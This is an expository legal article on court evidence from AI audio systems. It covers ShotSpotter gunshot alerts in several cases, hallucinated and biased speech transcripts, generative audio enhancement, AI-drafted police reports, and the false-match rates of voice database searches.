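The alert in *J.A.R.* was for a single shot in Riviera Beach, Florida, at 12:43 a.m. An officer watching surveillance cameras saw two people walking away from the area, and another officer found a gun on one of them, a minor. The charges were for carrying and possessing the gun, not firing it, so the alert served partly to explain why the police had come.

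The appeals court upheld the trial judge's finding that the evidence satisfied Daubert, though it could probably have reached the same result without saying much about the technology. It relied partly on Edgeworth's accuracy rate of 97% and an "error rate" of 0.41%. Those two numbers don't add up to 100%, so the second must leave out some kinds of error, and it probably counts only reported false alarms.

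The court also relied on the long history of multilateration, which armies used in World War I to locate artillery. That history supports the calculated location, but a classifier and a reviewer with a minute to decide judge whether the sound was gunfire. The court noted that a fourth sensor had confirmed the findings of the other three, but this also checked the location. Nobody had to prove that J.A.R. fired the shot, so these gaps mattered less than they would in a murder trial.

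In *Weeden*, two women told the Pittsburgh police in December 2018 that Angelo Weeden had fired at their car. They had heard four shots, and the car had two bullet holes. ShotSpotter reported two shots in the area where the women said the shooting happened, and officers had responded to that alert about two minutes before the women reached the police station. Two witnesses testified that Weeden had been with them all evening. Because the alert came before the women spoke to the police, it was good independent support for their account that somebody had fired a gun there, but it was not evidence that Weeden was the shooter.

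The difference between two shots and four does not discredit either the women's account or the printout's. The printout, which the prosecution offered, includes a warning that the sensors may miss some shots because of obstructions, enclosed spaces or small-caliber weapons. Two bullets hitting a car might also sound like two more shots to the people inside it. But if the number of shots had been an element of the crime, neither account could have established it.

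That printout, called an Investigative Lead Summary, contained automatically generated data that no forensic engineer had reviewed. It carried a warning that it should be used only for initial investigation. The detective who introduced it at trial had not helped prepare it and did not know whether anyone at the company had checked its data.

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden* (Todd, 2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not bar the gunshot detection system's printout from evidence, because the system had collected the data to help police respond to an emergency. The court did not decide whether the data was reliable, because Weeden had not raised that objection at trial.

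Two justices concurred with reservations. Wecht (2023), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden*, argued that the summary had many features of the unreliable evidence that cross-examination is meant to test. He read the company's warning as an admission that the data was unreliable. That goes slightly too far, because the warning concerns possible changes after review, but a prosecutor who ignores it should have to explain why. Brobson (2023), in *Commonwealth v. Weeden*, joined the majority in full but wrote that he was not "entirely at ease". The decision is a poor precedent for ShotSpotter's accuracy because the court never considered that question.

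### The moved location in *Rios*

Kenneth Lopez died of gunshot wounds in an alley in Springfield, Massachusetts, in March 2015. ShotSpotter had recorded five shots at 2:32 a.m. on March 24, but its automatic report placed them 200 to 300 yards (about 180 to 275 meters) from where a resident later found his body, which is 7 to 11 times the 25-meter radius. The report included a comment that the location was possibly wrong.

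The police asked the company for a forensic report. An employee, Ronald Cayabyab, removed what he judged to be echoes and recalculated the location. The new location was the address where the body lay. At trial, he agreed that he had manually selected some of the data and reprocessed it by a method he would not disclose. His report did not mention the echoes. Cross-examination also suggested that he might have had undocumented discussions with the police before he settled on the location.

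Removing echoes is a legitimate correction, as the example with the 75-meter error shows, but choosing which sounds to remove is difficult. Suppose each of four sensors picked up two possible arrivals for a shot, one direct and one reflected. An analyst choosing one from each sensor would have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations, which could point to many different places. If the analyst knew where the body was and kept the combination that placed the shot closest to it, the result would tend to agree with the police whether or not the shot came from there.

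The correct combination should fit all four sensors well, while most others should not. Cayabyab could therefore have defended his choice by giving the arrival times for both calculations. A second analyst who did not know where the body was could also have repeated the work. Greene's testimony in California made such checks more important. He said that analysts adjust the data by hand, called reprocessing "simply a byproduct" of the system's intended use, and confirmed that nobody outside the company had validated it.

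Rios's lawyer asked the judge to exclude Cayabyab's testimony because the company had refused to explain his calculations, but the judge admitted the testimony. After the conviction, electrical engineer Robert Maher stated for the defense that the forensic report contained too little information to assess the accuracy of the calculations. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) by the New England Innocence Project and the Innocence Project supported a new trial.

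The Supreme Judicial Court upheld the murder conviction in May 2025. The new location was probably right, since police had found a bullet a few feet from the body and a taxi driver had dropped the two men off nearby shortly after 2 a.m. The evidence of guilt was also overwhelming, since Rios had described the killing in a secretly recorded conversation and had told several people about it. But the other evidence supported the ShotSpotter report, rather than the other way around, so the decision does not show that reprocessing would have been good enough if the location had been in real doubt.

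In a footnote, the court wrote that judges should allow a reliability hearing on the forensic use of ShotSpotter if a party asks for one. It knew of no Massachusetts court that had held one. Rios could not benefit from this guidance because his lawyer had not asked for a hearing.

The case also shows how quickly evidence can disappear, since the system could overwrite its data 72 hours after an alert. The police contacted the company on March 27, as that period was ending, and arrested Rios on April 2. Defendants cannot save audio that the system erases before their arrest, so the police should ask the company to preserve the recordings from every sensor, including any that do not support the reported location.

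### Counting shots in *Hardy* and *Simmons*

An undercover officer in Oakland saw Kawan Hardy fire a handgun toward a passing car in September 2018. One of the charges was assault with a semi-automatic firearm, so prosecutors had to prove the type of gun, but nobody recovered it. The officer had heard "six or seven" shots and testified that a revolver could fire only five or six. Police found six casings. A ShotSpotter recording contained seven sharp sounds, and a seventh shot would have ruled out a revolver.

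The prosecutor told the judge that he was offering the recording only to explain why officers had gone to the scene, not to show that the sounds were gunshots. The judge admitted it without a hearing on the technology, and the prosecutor then argued to the jury that the recording proved seven shots were fired. The jurors asked to review it during deliberations. Hardy was sentenced to 19 years and 8 months, including 19 years for the semi-automatic firearm count.

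The California Court of Appeal reversed that conviction in 2021 because the trial judge should have first held a hearing under the state's version of the Frye test. It let stand Hardy's conviction for shooting at an occupied vehicle, which did not depend on the type of gun. The prosecution argued that the recording was admissible because the officer found it "consistent" with what he had heard. The court answered that the officer's account might help authenticate the recording but did not make it reliable on the only point that mattered. An officer who remembers "six or seven" shots would find a recording of either number consistent with that memory.

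The court sent the case back for the missing hearing and allowed the trial judge to reinstate the conviction if the evidence passed. It did not find ShotSpotter unreliable. The lesson of *Hardy* is that the expert at such a hearing must show how often the system counts shots correctly, and evidence that it usually sends officers to the right street does not show this.

The number of shots was also central in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025), a civil case in the Second Circuit. A police officer in Rochester, New York, shot Silvon Simmons in 2016 and said that Simmons had fired first. Simmons said he had no gun, although police found one with a spent casing in the chamber a few feet from where he fell. Everyone agreed that the officer had fired four times, so a fifth shot would support the officer's account.

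The system at first reported only three sounds and classified them as helicopter noise. Greene later found five on the recordings and reclassified them as gunshots. The first came at 9:09:35 p.m., and the other four began about two seconds later. The first sound could have been some other kind of bang, but it could not have been an echo of the officer's shots, because an echo comes after the sound that causes it.

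In the earlier criminal case, the jury acquitted Simmons of everything except one weapons charge. The judge then set aside that conviction, partly because Greene had testified as an expert, without a prior hearing, that the sounds were gunshots. In the civil trial, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York let jurors hear the audio and let Greene explain how the system had recorded it, but did not let him give an opinion on whether the sounds were gunshots. The jury found for the officers, and the appeals court upheld the rulings in a summary order that sets no precedent.

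This compromise keeps an untested expert opinion from influencing the jury, but it leaves jurors to identify gunshots by ear. Untrained listeners did badly when researchers asked them to compare voices, and there is no obvious reason to assume they are good at telling a gunshot from another bang. In *Simmons*, jurors could compare the first sound with four that everyone accepted as gunshots on the same recording. If a recording had only one bang, jurors could not make that comparison, and a judge would have a stronger reason to require tested expert evidence or exclude the recording.

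The company describes the ruling much more broadly. In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, Clark and Dooher, the company's chief executive and head of litigation support, write that a court has confirmed that the technology meets "the highest standards of accuracy, transparency, and due process". The appeals court decided only that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in admitting the audio. The system had first classified the sounds as helicopter noise, and the court treated that as a matter for the jury to weigh.

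### The withdrawn evidence against Michael Williams

Safarian Herring was fatally shot in Michael Williams's car in Chicago in May 2020. Williams, who drove him to a hospital, said the shot came from another car. Prosecutors charged Williams with murder, arguing that he had fired inside his own car. They relied on a silent security video and a ShotSpotter report that placed a gunshot near where the video showed his car. No witness had seen him fire and police had no murder weapon, so the case depended heavily on the report.

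According to Williams's lawyers, the software first classified the sound as a firework, and a reviewer changed the label to gunfire. A company engineer later changed the address to one about a mile away, on the street where Williams had been driving. The company answered that the engineer had only corrected the address to match the location the sensors had identified. If so, the original arrival times should have supported the final address, and disclosing them would have settled the point simply.

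Even a correct location would not have shown which of two cars the shot came from if both were within the alert's margin of error. The company's warning, quoted in *Weeden*, lists enclosed spaces among the reasons sensors may miss a shot. If the gun had gone off inside a closed car, the prosecution would have had to explain why several sensors picked up a loud bang.

The defense asked for a Frye hearing. Brighton Park Neighborhood Council, Lucy Parsons Labs and Organized Communities Against Deportations supported the request in their *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021). Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence instead of defending it. In July 2021, they asked the judge to dismiss the case for lack of evidence, after Williams had spent almost a year in jail. No court ruled on the changed label or address.

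## AI transcripts and enhanced recordings

Errors in a transcript are often harder to detect than a false gunshot alert, which an officer can check by looking for casings. A lawyer usually has only the recording to check a transcript against, and once she has read the transcript, she may hear its words in the recording even if no one said them.

### How software writes words that nobody spoke

Speech recognition software used to have separate components for identifying speech sounds, spelling them out and choosing likely words. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* that modern systems use a single neural network trained on years' worth of recordings and transcripts. The network produces the words most probable given the sound and the patterns of language in its training data.

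On a clear recording, the sound mostly determines the words in the transcript. When noise covers a word, the software relies more on language patterns and may write something likely that the speaker did not say. Sometimes the text has no connection to the sound at all, such as a fluent sentence where the recording has only silence. Engineers call this a hallucination. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one result of a wider failure, in which the audio no longer adequately guides the transcript.

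A human typist who can't make out a word can leave a gap. In the recordings they studied, Harrington and her co-authors found 69 stretches of speech that they could not reliably understand. The transcription software wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

Covert recordings are the worst case for AI transcription. The Australian phonetician Helen Fraser notes that secrecy makes it hard to control the recording conditions, so voices overlap, speakers sit at different distances from the microphone, and background noise covers some of the words. The recordings may also contain long silences, where invented text tends to appear, and nobody has a correct transcript to check for errors against.

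### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate (WER):

WER = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a hidden microphone records a man saying these 20 words:

> I did see the gun in his car that night but I never touched it or told anybody about it.

One wrong word in a 20-word statement gives a word error rate (WER) of 5%, whether the software writes "anyone" for "anybody", which leaves the meaning unchanged, or "didn't" for "did", which turns an admission into a denial. A vendor could describe both transcripts as 95% accurate.

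The first kind of error occurred in one of Harrington and colleagues' recordings, where "I did look at that" was transcribed as "I didn't look at that". They tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, each speaking into his own microphone in a quiet room. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and most were substitutions. About 88% of the substitutions changed the meaning. More than a quarter changed it while still making sense and sounding like the original words, which makes them the hardest errors for a reader to notice. There were about 16 of these in each five-minute extract.

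### Invented text from 2023 to 2026

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test for invented text in AI transcripts. The researchers ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through Whisper, once in April 2023 and again in May. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented text tended to change from one run to the next, the researchers looked for segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. They then checked those segments by hand.

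"Careless Whisper" reports confirmed invented text in 187 audio segments, or 1.4%. In about 38% of these, the invented text was harmful, such as a description of violence or a made-up relationship. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". The segments averaged 10 seconds, so at this rate an hour of speech would contain about five invented passages. The true rate was probably higher, because the method compared two transcriptions of each segment and missed inventions that were the same in both.

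The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Longer pauses made invented text more likely, which is a concern for police interviews in which a suspect hesitates or stays silent.

Those figures are out of date. When the researchers retested the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful inventions on the same recordings, although the software got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them. Services from five other companies invented nothing on the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues therefore believed the problem was specific to OpenAI, but the comparison favored the other companies because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed.

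Newer work shows that the problem is wider. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had annotators compare the output of seven models, three of them from Nvidia, with recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, sometimes in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct. They did so in 21% to 44% of clips, but the researchers had picked clips on which the models disagreed, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. When the researchers tested automatic detectors on one model's output, the best one found 58% of the clips with invented text, and nearly half of the clips it flagged had none.

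Many of the invented phrases were short, such as "okay", "thank you" and "yeah". These do little harm in an earnings call, but in an interrogation, an invented "yeah" after "Did you know he had a gun?" would read as a confession to part of the crime. All seven models invented these same phrases, so agreement between two programs on a "yeah" does not confirm that anyone said it.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues showed in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) that sounds other than speech can also trigger such phrases. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), they found that one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

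Removing silence before transcription is an obvious remedy, but a silence detector can also remove quiet speech. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven current systems in October and November 2026. On whispered English, putting a silence detector in front of Whisper raised its WER from 10.1% to 51.4%. Two systems with nearly the same WER on quiet dictation, 7.4% and 7.3%, had WERs of 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered speech. The researchers work for a dictation company, and most of their English results come from one speaker. Still, people in covert recordings often lower their voices, so a laboratory should test how systems handle quiet speech before choosing one.

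### Results on poor recordings

In *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, Loakes (2024) tested eight transcription services on a 44-second recording of a band rehearsal with four voices, instruments and overlapping talk. A 2023 version of Whisper performed best, with a word error rate of 50%. Another service transcribed a question about a hand signal as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?"

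The file format also changed Whisper's transcript. From an uncompressed WAV file, Whisper correctly transcribed a phrase about "another big drum fill", but from an MP3 of the same sound it wrote "not being comfortable with my weight". People found this rehearsal hard too. Of the 40 who transcribed a section of it, the best 11 got between 50% and 62% of the material right.

Newer models still do badly on police audio. In *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared three models' transcripts of Baltimore police radio with human transcripts. The newer of two Whisper versions made more errors than the older, though the older version systematically missed the numbers that make up police codes. *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription* (2026) describes how software turns such codes into unrelated everyday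 words.

| Recording | Software | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation in a quiet room (Mansoor and colleagues) | Eleven current systems | 7–14% |
| Whispered dictation (Mansoor and colleagues) | The same systems | 5–47% |
| Conversation in a quiet room (Harrington and colleagues) | CrisperWhisper | About 10% |
| Band rehearsal (Loakes) | Best attempt, 2023 | 50% |
| Baltimore police radio (Molloy and colleagues) | Two versions of Whisper, and Qwen | 48–68% |

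Some programs attach a confidence score to their output, but these scores may not show a reviewer which parts need checking. In *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, Chaparala, Huang and Morgan (2026) found that the models' internal scores did not distinguish good transcripts of police radio from bad ones.

### Accent, dialect and language

Error rates also depend on who is speaking. In a 2020 study of five commercial systems, Koenecke and colleagues found an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are out of date, but the gap persists in later audits. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined six services with transcripts from October 2023. WER was about 5 percentage points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers after the researchers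 adjusted for aphasia, education, pauses and background noise.

British research shows a similar pattern. Loakes describes a 2023 study by Harrington in which three transcription services made more errors on West Yorkshire speech than on standard southern English. An accent's average error rate is still a poor guide to the rate for one speaker. Among 99 speakers of the same southern accent, one service's word error rate ranged from 11% to 33%.

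Errors in names and religious terms are a particular danger. In the Bradford and Leicester recordings, the software changed "Khalsa Panth", a term for the Sikh community, to "Khartoum". An investigator who did not know the term might think the speaker was discussing the capital of Sudan.

AI transcripts can omit whole passages when speakers switch languages. When Mansoor and colleagues set the software to expect only English, three of the systems dropped the non-English part of a two-language recording at least 86% of the time. The resulting transcript can read smoothly, with no sign that part of the conversation is missing.

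### Why a wrong transcript is hard to undo

The standard safeguard is to have a person check the transcript against the recording. This check is less reliable than it seems because of priming, in which a suggested wording changes what a listener hears.

*Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, a 2011 article by Fraser and two co-authors, reports an experiment that used an emergency call from the New Zealand murder case against David Bain. A police officer thought an indistinct part of the call contained the words "I shot the prick", and the prosecution wanted to give the jury a transcript that included them. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer was wrong, although they disagreed about what Bain had said. The Supreme Court kept the disputed words out of the retrial, and the jury acquitted him. In the experiment, participants listened to the call while the researchers gradually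 revealed evidence about the case. The article's subtitle indicates that participants continued to hear the wording after it was suggested to them.

An Australian murder case, by contrast, ended in a conviction after a detective's transcript of a covert recording included a phrase about a "pact". *The power and persistence of contextual priming* (Fraser and Stevenson, 2014) later showed that the transcript was inaccurate but still strongly influenced what listeners heard. An application to review the conviction failed on the grounds that the law already recognizes that police transcripts may be wrong, and that the trial judge had followed the usual safeguards. That reasoning is unconvincing. If a jury can rely on a phrase nobody spoke even when the judge follows every safeguard, the safeguards need to change. In 2017, this case and others led Australian linguists to call on judges to reform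 how courts handle such transcripts.

In *Assisting listeners to hear words that aren't there*, Fraser (2018) showed how easily this happens by asking listeners to find a phrase she had made up, "Adelaide bank account", in the same recording. Readers can try the experiment themselves in the University of Melbourne's *Research report* on it.

Under Australian law, the recording is the evidence and the transcript is only an aid to hearing it. If the parties cannot agree on the wording, the judge is expected to listen personally. Fraser and Loakes explain that competing transcripts normally go to the jury, on the theory that understanding English requires only common knowledge. But Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, found that a listener's confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy. A judge who hears "I shot the prick" clearly after reading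 it in a transcript has learned very little about what the caller said. If twelve jurors read the same transcript and hear the same words, their agreement is not independent confirmation, because they all started from the same suggestion.

Fraser's experiments used police transcripts, but there is no reason to expect a machine transcript to be harmless. Harrington and colleagues, who have extensive phonetic training, missed several of the software's errors in their first rounds of review. In a pilot study they describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was good.

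### Filtering and generative restoration

If the words in a recording are hard to hear, a lawyer may ask an expert to enhance it. Vendors use "enhancement" for two very different processes.

A simple noise filter removes energy from a recording, so it can damage a word but cannot add one. It measures the noise during a pause and subtracts that amount from each frequency band. If a band has 7 units of energy during the pause and 10 while someone speaks, the filter keeps 3. If the noise had dropped to 5 units while the person was speaking, the filter would also have removed 2 units of speech. This could erase the quiet end of "didn't".

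Generative restoration adds sounds that were not in the recording. A developer trains a neural network on pairs of clean and degraded recordings, and the network learns to produce the most plausible clean version of a degraded sample. A phone line cuts off the high frequencies that carry much of the difference between "s" and "f". Given a muffled word that could be "sight" or "fight", the program still produces a crisp consonant. If it produces an "f", a juror hears "fight" clearly, with no sign that the original recording was ambiguous.

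Many AI noise reducers only turn frequency bands down, but a trained network selects which ones, so an expert cannot predict from a formula what they will remove. A laboratory can test any enhancement tool by degrading recordings of known words until they resemble the evidence, then checking whether listeners identify more words correctly after processing, regardless of whether the result sounds more pleasant.

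Enhancing a recording also does not make its automatic transcript safe to rely on. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) separated the voices in body-camera recordings before transcribing them with a small version of Whisper, and concluded that the combination was inadequate for analyzing critical incidents without human correction.

### What *State v. Puloka* means for sound

The leading US decision on AI enhancement concerns video. Washington State charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting that a bystander filmed on a phone. The 10-second original was already in evidence. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the defense offered an enhanced version because the original was blurred and low-resolution. Its expert had enhanced the video with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and ordinary editing software.

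In March 2024, the trial judge excluded the enhanced version under Frye. The defense could show that film-makers used the program widely, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge held the relevant field to be forensic video analysis, which had not accepted it. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* reports that the judge also found that neither the defense expert, nor other analysts, nor the court could evaluate what the program had done. By contrast, a traditional method of enlarging an image copies the nearest existing pixel, so an analyst can trace every part of the result to the original. The judge also feared confusion and "a time-consuming trial within a trial" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024).

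Most of this reasoning also applies to generative restoration of speech. Approval from podcasters and film editors does not show that a program preserves the words, because they may like it for making voices sound natural. The main question an expert will need to answer on cross-examination is which sounds came from the recording and which came from the program.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. *Puloka* is a trial court's ruling, so it does not bind other courts. Forensic laboratories have used audio filters for decades, and nothing in the decision supports excluding a recording merely because a documented filter changed the file. The jurors in *Puloka* could also learn something useful from watching the original. If a covert recording is unintelligible without processing, excluding the enhanced version may leave the jury with no usable audio, but admitting it is also riskier because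 jurors cannot use the original to catch false sounds added by the processing.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some police departments use AI to draft their reports. A program such as Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative for the officer to edit and sign. An error in the transcript can therefore end up in a statement that appears to record what the officer remembers. The rewriting also removes clues, such as broken grammar, that might have alerted a reader of the transcript to the error.

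California's SB 524, signed in October 2025, responds to part of this problem. *Penal Code section 13663* requires police agencies to have a policy that each report written with AI must identify the program, state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part", and carry the signature of the officer who prepared it. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's note for public agencies, adds that the program must keep an audit trail showing who used it, who made changes and which footage it drew on. An AI draft does not count as the officer's statement unless it is the final report.

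The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. LCW reads this as covering every draft, and keeping them all is the safer practice. The digital rights group EFF supported the law because comparing the first draft with the final report shows which parts the officer wrote. EFF had complained that the technology made it hard to tell whether an officer was lying about which parts were his or her own. Utah has also passed a law on AI-written reports.

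Keeping the first draft will not reveal every error. If the software wrongly adds "he reached for his waistband" and the officer leaves it in, the first draft and the final report will match. Only the body-camera recording can reveal the mistake, and the intermediate transcript can show whether it arose in speech recognition or in writing the narrative. An agency should keep the recording, the transcript, the first draft and the final report. It would also be sensible for officers to write down what they remember before they see a draft, because a fluent account of an incident may influence their memory of it.

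### A procedure for disputed words

AI transcripts are useful for finding passages in hundreds of hours of recordings. When the exact words matter, people should transcribe the passage from scratch. Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that manual transcription takes 4 to 10 times as long as the recording, so a disputed two-minute passage would take each transcriber 8 to 20 minutes, and longer if the sound is poor.

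1. Secure the original file and work from a copy.
2. Choose at least two trained transcribers who know the speakers' language and dialect. Don't tell them the charge, what either side thinks the words are, or what the software wrote.
3. Have them work separately from the unprocessed sound. If they need a filtered version, they should record what they heard before and after using it.
4. Require them to mark every doubtful word, give alternatives, and leave a gap where they cannot identify the speech.
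5. Compare their versions, and only then compare them with the AI transcript. If a transcriber changes a word after seeing another version, keep both readings and the reason for the change.
6. Log the program, version, language setting, file format and every processing step, including any silence removal, and save the output of every run for the other side to examine.
7. Play the original in court before anyone shows the jury a transcript or plays an enhanced version. If the transcribers could not agree on the crucial words, the judge should consider allowing no transcript of that passage at all.

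For the man in the car, the result might look like this:

> I [did / didn't] see the gun in his car that night but I never [one or two words unclear] or told anybody about it.

This version is less useful to the prosecution than a clean sentence with "did" and less useful to the defense than one with "didn't". If it is impossible to tell from the recording which word he used, neither side should be able to give the jury a transcript that presents one of them as certain.

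## Acting on AI audio output during an investigation

Police can act on a voice score or a gunshot alert long before anyone contests it in court, if anyone ever does. Under US law, an officer may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts suggesting that this person is involved in a crime. Police generally need probable cause, a higher standard, to arrest someone or search a home. Neither standard requires the software to pass a fixed test.

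### Searching a database of voices

In the ransom case, the police already suspected Hale and compared his voice with the caller's. Suppose instead that they have no suspect and compare the call with 10,000 stored voices. The software has a false alarm rate of 0.5% and a 90% chance of finding the caller if his voice is in the database.

wrong hits = 9,999 × 0.005 = about 50

chance that a given hit is right = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 50) = about 1.8%

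That is the best case, because it assumes the caller is in the database. If he is not, all 50 or so hits are wrong. A database of 200,000 voices would produce about 1,000 wrong hits at the same error rate.

A stricter threshold would reduce wrong hits, but it is hard to show that a threshold is strict enough. Even if the software still found the caller 90% of the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for a hit to be right half the time. The call-center validation described earlier had 11,556 different-speaker pairs per condition, so a system with that rate would be expected to make only about one false alarm in each condition.

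The same software is far more useful once other evidence has narrowed the list of suspects. If the kidnapper must be one of 20 men who knew the victim's route home, the search produces about 0.1 wrong hits on average, and a hit is right about 90% of the time.

A hit from a large database is therefore a lead, and police should test it against evidence that doesn't depend on the voice. Suppose phone records place the ransom phone in one district, and 1% of innocent people in the database were there at the time. On average, only 0.5 of the 50 people wrongly matched would also have been there, so a matched person who was in the district has about a 64% chance of being the caller. A second voice program would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

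The detective should decide what to check before looking into the people on the list. If he looks for any of ten possible links to the crime, and each has a 1% chance of turning up by coincidence, about 5 of the 50 innocent people will have at least one.

### Voice databases and prison calls

Large voice databases already exist. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that police in China's Anhui province had collected 70,000 voice patterns by 2015. In 2018, The Intercept described an EU-funded project in which INTERPOL tested a system for matching voices from intercepted calls and social media. The Intercept reported in 2019 that prisons in New York, Texas and other US states had enrolled hundreds of thousands of prisoners' voices, and that some prisoners had to take part to keep using the phone.

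Prisons use these voices partly to check whether a caller is the prisoner whose account is being charged, which is easier than searching a database. If prisoners make 200 of 10,000 calls on someone else's account, software with the error rates above would flag 180 of those calls and 49 of the other 9,800, so about 79% of its flags would be correct. Some systems also look for the voices of people outside who talk to several prisoners. Those people may never have agreed to enrollment, and a wrong match can link them to a stranger's crimes.

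Other software monitors what people say. Verus, a product of LEO Technologies, transcribes prison calls with Amazon's speech recognition and searches the text for keywords, as the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in 2021. *MIT Technology Review* reported in December 2025 that Securus, a large prison phone company, had trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons to look for planned crimes.

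Planned crimes are presumably rare in these calls, which makes false alarms a serious problem. If 1 call in 10,000 involved a planned crime, and the software flagged 90% of those calls and 1% of the rest, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Slang, noisy lines and the higher transcription error rates for Black speakers could lower that share further. A vendor's list of crimes prevented doesn't show how often the software is wrong, because it leaves out the false flags.

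Simpler failures, such as recording calls that should be exempt, also matter because keyword software would search those calls like any others. In 2018, the phone provider GTL acknowledged that it had recorded 1,079 calls from jails in Orange County, California, to lawyers whose numbers should have been exempt.

Someone should listen to the flagged words in the original call, and to enough of the surrounding conversation to understand them, before a prisoner loses phone access or police question a relative. This check is especially important in prison discipline, where the US Constitution requires only "some evidence" to support a decision to take away time earned toward early release.

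### When an alert justifies a stop

A gunshot alert gives police a location but doesn't identify a suspect. An officer who relies on an alert to stop a person infers both that someone fired a gun and that the person stopped was involved. Courts have mostly decided these cases on the second inference and left the first largely untested.

The leading federal appeals ruling is *United States of America v. Terrill A. Rickmon, Sr* (Flaum, 2020). At 4:40 a.m., ShotSpotter reported two shots on a short dead-end street in Peoria, Illinois, and then three more. The dispatcher also relayed reports of cars leaving and a man running away. About five and a half minutes after the first report, an officer stopped the only moving car he saw on the street. Rickmon, a passenger, had a gunshot wound in his leg and a handgun under his seat.

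The court upheld the stop because of the 911 information, the recent shots, the empty street and the officer's experience of gunfire there. It questioned whether a single alert would have been enough and did not decide how reliable the system was. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented, noting that nobody had described the car and that the officer admitted he would have stopped any car on the street. Her objection is strong because the caller had described a man on foot and the officer could see 15 to 20 people at the end of the street after stopping the car.

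In Washington, D.C., officers reached a block 90 seconds after hearing of a gunfire alert and found Chauncey Jones alone there, walking quickly away. Neighbors had also called 911. Jones, who was wearing headphones under his hood, did not respond when an officer called out to him. *United States of America v. Chauncey Allan Jones* (Pillard, 2021) upheld the stop because the officer could not see the headphones and did not have to rule out every innocent explanation. Jones had conceded that there was good reason to suspect gunfire, so the case did not test the alert's reliability.

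Pillard distinguished an earlier case, *United States v. Delaney*, in which officers heard shots from several directions on New Year's Eve and approached a couple kissing in a parked car. The same court had found no reasonable suspicion in that case, partly because the officers had not looked around the wider area. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), another federal appeals court rejected the stop of several men walking near the sound of gunfire in Richmond, Virginia, because the officers had nothing connecting any of them to the shots.

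### *Commonwealth v. Ford*

*Ford* is the most detailed Massachusetts ruling on the alert itself. At about 2:20 a.m. one night in May 2019, an officer in Chelsea received an alert for one address, followed by three more along Bellingham Street. He heard what seemed to be gunshots as he approached. Less than a minute after the last alert, which was for number 92, he saw Lincoln Ford in the doorway of number 86 and saw nobody else. He ordered Ford to the ground, and a search of Ford's pocket turned up a gun.

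The trial judge suppressed the gun. The only witness, the officer, testified that he did not know how the system worked and that many alerts were false alarms. The judge found the system unreliable in determining whether someone had fired a gun and where.

In February 2022, the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed that decision. It held that the judge should have considered the alerts together, since they formed "an acoustic trail of breadcrumbs" that ended beside Ford. It also wrote that the prosecution needed the system only to indicate possible gunshots, and that Ford had not requested a hearing on the system's scientific reliability.

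The trail is good evidence that the source of the noise was moving toward where Ford stood, but weaker evidence that the noise was gunfire. If one alert had a likelihood ratio of 5 for gunfire over fireworks, four independent alerts would have a combined ratio of 625. But a person walking down the street setting off the same kind of firework could cause the same false alert four times, and the combined ratio might then be little more than 5. The officer's own hearing adds something, though he could also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

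In *Defendant-Appellee's Application for Further Appellate Review*, Spurlock (2022) argued on Ford's behalf that the ruling had reversed the burden of proof. The prosecution has to justify a warrantless search, so in his view it should have to offer some evidence that the alerts were reliable. He did not ask for a full Daubert hearing. His position is reasonable because the defense can't easily challenge a system when the only witness knows nothing about it.

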